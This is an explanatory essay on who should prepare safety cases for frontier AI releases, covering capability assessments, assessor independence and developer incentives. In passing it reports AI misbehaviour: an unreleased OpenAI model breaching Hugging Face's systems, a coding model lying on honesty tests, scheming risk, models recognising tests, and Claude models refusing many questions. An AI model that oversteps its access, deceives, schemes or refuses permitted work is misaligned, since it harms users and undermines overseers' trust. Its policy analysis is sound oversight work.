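# Who should prepare the safety case for a frontier AI release? Developers, third parties and regulators

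## What safety cases and capability assessments are, and who prepares them

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies, called developers, build them. Before releasing a new system, a developer usually tests whether it could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests, together with a judgement about which dangerous tasks the system can do, make up a capability assessment. The developer then argues, more or less formally, that release is safe enough. If it writes this argument out in full, the result is a safety case. Developers mostly prepare this material themselves. They also profit from release, which is one reason why researchers, governments and some of the companies now ask who else should be involved.

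### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from older industries. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies once showed that their equipment was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must now approve a safety case before they license a facility. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether the method works. Practitioners mostly rate it well, while critics complain of false assurance, because a good case is hard to write and review.

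In a safety case, the writer argues step by step, and with evidence, that using a system in a stated setting is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds the word "defensible", which implies that a reader might challenge the argument. Buhl and colleagues divide a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their "scope" covers both the setting and the assumptions, but these go wrong in different ways, so it is easier to separate them and work with five parts.

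The *claim* is what the developer wants others to accept, and it has to be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and a developer could truthfully say it about a dangerous model. In a sketch of a case for a current model, Buhl and colleagues call the risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer has to argue that its system does not reach that level, and everyone presumes that it does until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

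The *argument* is a hierarchy of smaller claims that, if all true, establish the main claim. *Evidence* supports the smaller claims. The sketch lists a report on the developer's tests (with the method, results and test script), a report from outside red-teamers (who attack the system to find its weaknesses), a record of how experts chose the capabilities to worry about, and a forecast of how much later improvements will raise the system's abilities.

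*Assumptions* are the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It also allows for additional training using over 10% of the computing power of the original training run. Once progress exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

The *setting* is who can use the system, by what route and under what safeguards. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers normally draw a boundary around whatever the designer controls, state the conditions they expect outside it, and usually consider only intended use. A safety case for frontier AI that covered only intended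 use would miss a large part of the danger, because much of the worry concerns people who misuse a model on purpose.

### A capability assessment, step by step

A capability assessment is narrower in scope than a safety case. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to sell access to a new model and claims that it cannot complete a long network attack unaided, because it failed in all 10 test attempts.

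| Step | What the tester settles | The invented release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what harm with the system | Someone with little skill sets the model to break into a company's network |
| Task | A test that stands in for the threat | In a simulated network, the model starts on one machine and must work through a long chain of steps to take over a server |
| Elicitation | How hard to work for the system's best performance | The testers give the model common hacking tools and try several sets of instructions |
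| Score | What happened in the test | 0 successes in 10 attempts |
| Threshold | The level of ability at which the developer must act | A model that can complete the attack unaided needs extra safeguards before release |
| Judgement | What to conclude about the system | The model cannot complete a long network attack unaided, so it is below the threshold |

Assessors have to judge what the model could do on any network, in anyone's hands, from its score in ten runs on one simulated network. That judgement depends heavily on elicitation, or how well the testers bring out the model's abilities. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that developers'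 written policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Thresholds usually come from a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy for all of a developer's frontier systems. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical. The thresholds apply to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these levels itself and can change them. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined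 there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### How a test result enters the argument

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is an "inability argument", which claims that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into a list of capabilities that the system must not have, then offers evidence from a capability assessment that the system lacks each one.

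In the invented release, the argument might have three premises: severe harm through hacking requires a long attack on a network, the model cannot complete such an attack unaided, and no customer will make up the difference with skill or better software. If all three hold, the release poses no unacceptable risk from hacking. The 10 failed attempts are evidence for only the second premise. The first rests on expert opinion about hacking and the third on a guess about customers, and the test report would cover neither.

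A developer that stays under the threshold in its safety framework has followed its own policy. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must also defend the threshold and explain why a system below it is safe enough to deploy in the way the company has chosen.

An inability argument fails once a model starts to pass the test. The developer then has to argue either that its safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Both arguments are harder to make, and the capability assessment mostly shows that one of them is needed. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. Westover still held that view in November 2026, writing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that people do not know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model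 capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

### Preparer, reviewer and decider

Safety cases and capability assessments involve three roles. The preparer writes the document, the reviewer checks it, and the decider allows or refuses release. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer typically prepares the safety case, an independent third party such as an auditor reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to allow release.

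The body of the same paper is less strict, and the reviewer may be internal or external. In the version for self-regulation, a designated team writes the case, a second team in the same company evaluates and approves it, and senior management makes the decision. The invented release could easily go this way, with the company's security testers writing up the 10 attempts, colleagues from another department reading the write-up, and the chief executive signing off. All of these people work for the company that wants to sell the model. Anyone who cites the paper in favour of independent review should know that it also describes this arrangement.

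Outside the company, too, one body can both review a safety case and decide on it, as regulators sometimes do. Third-party auditors would also do both under a scheme that Westover describes and criticises. The developer would have to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and if the auditors were unconvinced, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

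People often use "outside assessment" to cover more than one of these jobs. An outsider who runs new tests on a model helps to prepare the evidence, while one who checks the company's report for flaws is reviewing it. Neither has any say over release unless someone grants it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI companies had already brought in outside researchers to test their models before OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". OpenAI describes their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That wording suggests that the safety case itself is still the company's.

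### What developers do now

The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes at release to describe a model's test results and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their models are and give their reasons. Either document may contain the material for a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues count a collection of relevant information as a safety case only if it comes with an argument for why the information is enough.

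At OpenAI, employees have written the safety reports. David Robinson wrote those for 12 launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained that the fast pace of launches left too little room for care; OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. The company has also run its safety cases programme in-house. Jasmine Wang co-led it after she returned to OpenAI in 2025, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that she and her colleagues Korbak and Balesni wrote after the company dismissed them.

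The people who review the work and make the decisions have also largely been insiders. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangements at three developers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind's own councils reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The law has begun to add duties to these arrangements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework includes provisions on model reporting and input from external experts.

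All of this assumed that the main time to argue for a model's safety was at release. That assumption weakened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, as the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because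 new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Under the guidelines, developers should have both people and AI agents check the training data. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. They should also attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find gaps, store transcripts where nobody can edit them, and run live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside or outside the company. They therefore do not settle who should prepare the safety case for a release.

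In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's summary of how a training run is approved lists written dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, who all hold posts at the company. He would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers. He would welcome the full list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

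By 18 November OpenAI was applying the idea more widely. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, with oversight from a board committee, but this wording does not commit OpenAI to sending any particular decision to either body.

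A more recent proposal would extend the duty to the whole industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want common standards under which companies themselves show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

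## What makes an assessor independent

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards exist for how they work with the companies they assess. Until such standards exist, each company can decide for itself what "independent" means.

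An assessor is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer cannot influence what the assessor finds and publishes. A fee is the obvious means of influence, but there are others, and an assessor free of one can still be subject to the rest.

### Seven test questions

| Part of independence | Test question |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Could the developer replace this assessor with a more agreeable one? |
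| Payment | Would the assessor lose money, now or later, by reporting that the system is unsafe? |
| Scope | Who chose the systems, dates and risks to examine, and can the assessor add to them? |
| Access | Can the developer withhold systems, records or staff once it sees where the work is heading? |
| Methods | Can the developer see or change the tests before the assessor runs them? |
| Publication | Can the assessor publish an unwelcome conclusion, and the reasons for it, without the developer's consent? |
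| Personal and career ties | Does anyone working on the assessment have friends, family, shares or job prospects at the developer? |

Who appoints an assessor matters even when the assessor is unpaid. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Few outsiders see such data, so an assessor in that position has a reason to hope for another invitation, which only the company can give.

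A developer can set the scope of an assessment even when it doesn't pay the assessor, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to find out how the company's agents had behaved, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. But OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's own summary, so an assessor who kept strictly to those dates would miss whatever happened on 6 July.

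Developers also control assessors' access to employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it wrote the review. Employees may also be afraid to talk. Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

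Methods are easier to protect, because software can help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind's staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents an obvious form of cheating, in which a developer trains its model to answer the test questions.

Developers have kept more control over publication than over any other part of an assessment. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's 2025 report before it came out. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood the review as a check for leaked secrets, with no power over METR's conclusions, but that understanding was informal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under agreements more favorable to METR. No company could veto the report, though each could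 redact non-public information about itself. Until a company approved the use of any such information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

An assessor with complete freedom to reach its own conclusions may still be unable to show its reasons. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had that freedom when it wrote its November 2026 report on the company. He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too.

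Personal ties are the hardest part to write rules for. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard includes questions about conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. In his hypothetical example, a man starts an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. The man gives her his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

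Some people who work on independent assessment used to work for AI developers. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may have to recruit from AI companies to get the technical skill they need, and that these recruits often hold shares they cannot yet sell. Assessors may also hope for a later job at the company they assess. A rule against hiring former AI company employees would make assessors more independent but probably worse at testing.

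### Competence, access and authority

To be useful, an independent assessor also needs competence, meaning the skill to run or judge the tests, and access, meaning enough time with the system, the records and the staff. If its verdict is to be binding, it also needs authority, meaning the power to delay or stop a release.

Independence, competence, access and authority can belong to four different people. In the invented release, a model failed all 10 attempts at a network attack. A retired judge with no link to the company is independent, but she cannot tell whether the testers gave the model decent tools. A hacking expert who left the company last year and kept his shares is competent, but nobody has shown him the test. A salesperson at the company has access, because her staff login opens the model and the transcripts, but she does not understand them. A minister who could ban the model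 by law has authority, but he has no technical training, has not seen the results and wants the company to build a data centre in his constituency.

An assessor's independence depends partly on who can take away its access, which is a separate matter from how much it may see. An outsider with a staff pass may see nearly everything, but the company can cancel the pass.

More often an assessor has some of these things but too little of another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate Astra in five business days before its release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then received only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR quotes. However skilled and impartial its staff were, four days limited what they could find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,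 told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### A nonprofit that takes no fee

METR gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it does accept access to unreleased models and "significant free tokens", meaning companies let it run their models without charging for all the computing power.

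METR acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quotes, that working with non-public models and getting free use of the companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The *Frontier Risk Report* describes some of the effects. METR offered the silent exit partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, and it objected to few redactions for the same reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. None of these choices suggests that it hid a danger, but a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would have wanted the comparisons.

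METR depends on developers' permission for most of its evaluations. Its website lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models, 12 labelled "Partnership" and three labelled "No company involvement". Those three are all about models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. METR has worked with the developer on every evaluation of a leading American model. A company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure, and it is hard to see how any voluntary standard could.

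More money would not remove an assessor's dependence on developers for access to unreleased models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in all of 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR is plainly much richer than it was. The money can pay for staff and computing power, and it makes METR less likely to need a developer's fees, but it does not oblige a developer to show METR an unreleased model.

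Gyges makes a broader attack in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Four days before the essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

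The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges considers METR candid but thinks the wording understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

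METR had conceded part of this before Gyges wrote. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. The *Frontier Risk Report* also warns that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees and that Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. METR maintains, however, that its published conclusions hold up despite its conflicts of interest, and its policy is to reduce those conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

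So little dispute remains about authority. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it was Amodei who made the comparison with bank supervisors. The social ties are more serious. They do not show that any particular METR report is wrong, and disclosing them lets readers discount for them. But readers have to guess how much to discount, whereas the rules for accountants would remove the conflicted person from the work.

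### Insiders, contractors, governments and rivals

A separate team inside the developer fails nearly every test of independence, since the company hires its members, pays them and decides what they may publish. It can still be independent of the people whose work it checks. While METR was reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team was writing a parallel review, and METR received an unredacted draft of that review. Such a team can catch a colleague's mistake and may see more than any outsider, but it is much less able to resist the chief executive. When a developer calls an internal review independent, readers need to know who the reviewers are independent of.

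Paid contractors defend their fees on the grounds that skilled work costs money. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it refuses any job where payment depends on the result. It also turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest.

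These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, but they do less to protect an assessor from losing its next contract. An assessor that gets most of its income from one company can lose that income without anyone breaking a rule, a risk that Koivula and Tlaie also raise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Refusing a fee does not remove the fear of loss, because an assessor such as METR could still lose access.

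Some contractors have other business with the developer. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in other businesses, NPR reported. Anthropic has said that in the long term, funding for such work should come from pooled or government sources.

Investors can also affect an assessor's independence. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do professional tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Pulse 2.0 reports in *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. In *Investing in Vals*, the firm writes that every market eventually needs "an independent scorekeeper". A reader judging Vals's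 independence would want to know how much of its revenue comes from the developers it scores, and whether its investors also own shares in them. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This gap could matter for METR too, because a donor can own part of a developer without working there.

A government institute is largely independent of developers in appointment and payment. No developer can replace the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, and taxpayers fund it. But when it tests a model by voluntary agreement, the developer still decides whether to provide access, when, and for how long. The institute is hardly more independent in this respect than METR, which it helps fund.

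Governments also have their own interests. CNBC describes President Trump as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An institute under such a government might be independent of the companies and still feel pressure to treat them leniently. Testing a model also doesn't give an institute the authority to decide whether it is released. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer makes that decision. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim wrote that OpenAI's model might or might not be safe to release, and that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

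Rival developers have the skill and computing power that nonprofits struggle to get. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though it thought OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

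Neither company depended on the other for income, and each chose its own methods. But a company can gain customers by finding faults in a rival's models, which is a reason to distrust harsh results. There is also reason to distrust gentle results, because each company knew the other was testing its models in return, and both would suffer if the public came to think the whole industry was unsafe. The mixture of praise and criticism in 2025 is consistent with either motive. AEF-1 does little to address these conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that it requires an evaluator to disclose whether a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The exercise also could not have delayed a launch, because the models tested were already on the market.

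## Arguments for and against developers preparing their own safety cases

Every possible outside assessor has ties or interests of its own, so it isn't enough to point out that developers lack independence. Critics also need a reason to expect developers' assessments to go wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on evaluating how AI models handle sensitive topics, holds that the companies building these systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. Applied to safety cases, the argument has four premises:

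1. The developer gains from release.
2. That gain biases the developer's judgement, even if nobody is dishonest.
3. An assessment contains many discretionary choices, such as which threat to test, how hard to work at elicitation, where to set the threshold and what to leave out.
4. Someone who reviews the finished document cannot recover those choices.

If all four are true, the critics conclude, someone without the gain should prepare the assessment.

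### Gains from release and losses from disaster

A release brings in revenue, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. But a company whose model helped someone kill thousands of people would face lawsuits and might not survive them. It could not count on the defence that it had tested as much as other developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. This was a breach of duty even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

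The prospect of losses best motivates companies to improve safety when customers notice accidents and stay away. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, made a similar point in testimony on offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. After the Second World War only 20% of the American public was willing to fly, so Boeing could not build a commercial airline industry without making flying safer. In offshore oil, the link between safety and profit was less clear. AI developers are in the airlines' position when a model makes everyday mistakes, since customers see them, but customers don't leave because of a catastrophe that has never happened.

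A company also cannot lose more than it has. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more harm than the industry could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a release, the public would also gain $5 billion, and the worst accident would bankrupt the developer and do $5 trillion of damage. The developer's expected gain exceeds its expected loss if the chance of the accident is below 1%, but the public's does only if the chance is below 0.1%. At 0.5%, the developer could assess the risk honestly and still want to release a model that the public should refuse.

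So the fear of disaster gives developers a real reason to be careful, though a weaker one than the public has.

### Bias without dishonesty

Some of the best evidence that a developer's gain from a release puts pressure on its judgement comes from inside Anthropic. Under the company's old Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a slowdown. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes the same incentive in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or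 even a pause.

Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. He may be right, but he would find it hard to tell, because each call can be reasonable on its own even when nearly all of them lean towards release.

Removing the financial incentive would still leave confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. People who have spent a year making a model safe will expect it to be safe, whether or not they own shares, and an outsider who admires the developer may expect the same.

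Anthropic responded to the pressure by making less depend on its assessments. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and began to rely more on published risk reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky welcomed the end of requirements that he felt were "distorting our safety efforts". The new reports come out every three to six months, on a schedule that does not match model releases, and Karnofsky sees their not blocking anything as an advantage, according to a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous if the admission has no consequences, but such an admission does not stop the company from going ahead. A developer's assessment of its own model therefore becomes harder to trust as more depends on it.

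The alternative is to leave the financial stakes in place but separate the assessors from the people who build and sell the model. This would reduce the bias but not remove it. Even if the assessors reported to the board and their pay did not depend on launch dates, they would probably own shares in the company and would know what a delay would cost.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt says it is not obvious that an outside group without conflicts of interest would be much better than employees at the companies with relatively strong safety teams. He still favours outside review, partly because he expects the best outsiders to know more than the internal teams at many or most frontier companies. He also argues that people can criticise a company for turning away a named outside group, but may never learn who sits on an internal team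 or why its membership changed.

### The choices inside an assessment

Bias can do little harm if the tester has no choices to make. In the hypothetical release, each choice behind the 10 failed attempts could have an honest explanation.

| Choice | Option that makes release easier | An honest reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Test only attacks by people with little skill | They are the largest group of possible attackers |
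| Elicitation | Stop after a few sets of instructions | The last two made no difference |
| Attempts | Run the task 10 times | Each run is slow and expensive |
| Threshold | Count only attacks that the model completes unaided | This is easy to score |
| Omission | Leave out a run that failed at the last step | The rules count it as a failure |

The number of attempts alone could decide whether testing reveals a dangerous ability. A model that completes the attack one time in ten would fail 10 attempts in a row about 35% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A developer that stops after 10 attempts therefore has a fair chance of missing the ability, even though it has done nothing dishonest.

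Other choices concern what to believe before seeing the evidence, and test results cannot settle which starting estimate is right. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt considers the risk that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Even if all the available evidence looked favourable, he can imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%. To get the existential risk down to 0.25%, he would then need further evidence about 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. By similar arithmetic, someone who started at 1% would need evidence only about four times as likely, and someone who started at 10% would need evidence about 44 times as likely.

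The choice of threats also depends on who is choosing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers mostly come from certain places and social groups, often very different from those of the people AI harms most. It lists the greater diversity of outside evaluators as an advantage separate from their independence.

A disclosure rule could expose many of these choices by requiring the developer to publish, for example, the number of attempts, the instructions it tried, any near misses and the threats it decided not to test. Readers could then see that 10 attempts were too few. This works well for deliberate decisions, but a company cannot disclose an attack that none of its staff thought of. Disclosure rules also don't guarantee candour. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking"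 of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance with procedures.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, and that readers often need expert help to interpret what is disclosed. They conclude that transparency alone cannot tell the public how far to trust a developer. A disclosure rule would reduce the room for bias, but would still leave enough to matter when a result is close to the threshold.

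### What a reviewer can recover

Critics of developer-prepared safety cases are right if the reviewer sees only the finished document. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. In the invented release, a write-up of 10 failures would look the same whether the model failed at the first step every time or came within one step of success.

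The obvious remedy is to give reviewers the raw records. They would see from the transcripts how close the model came, and could check the logs for an eleventh run that the testers had thrown away. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to much more, including the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to set their own criteria rather than only check the company's chosen tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers work inside the developer continuously, which would let them see choices as people make them.

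Records have two limits. First, reviewers have to trust that the company has handed over everything important. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Second, records only cover tests that someone ran. Reviewers who suspect a gap must test the model themselves, which means they also help prepare the safety case.

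Most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the critics are right about the most common kind of review. They are only partly right about reviewers who have the records, enough time and access to the model. That kind of review also depends on developers' willingness to share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, expresses hope that such work would counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, but also concern that published criticism might discourage companies from sharing their safety cases at all.

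### Developers write the standards too

Gallagher thinks the usual complaint about companies grading their own homework is too mild, because developers also write the standards by which others judge them. California's and New York's laws require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but mostly leave the content to the companies.

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also decide how to interpret it. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI released its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model itself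 misbehaving. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

An auditor would not solve this problem. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, but readers would learn very little from that. The same would be true if a third party prepared the whole safety case but used the developer's thresholds.

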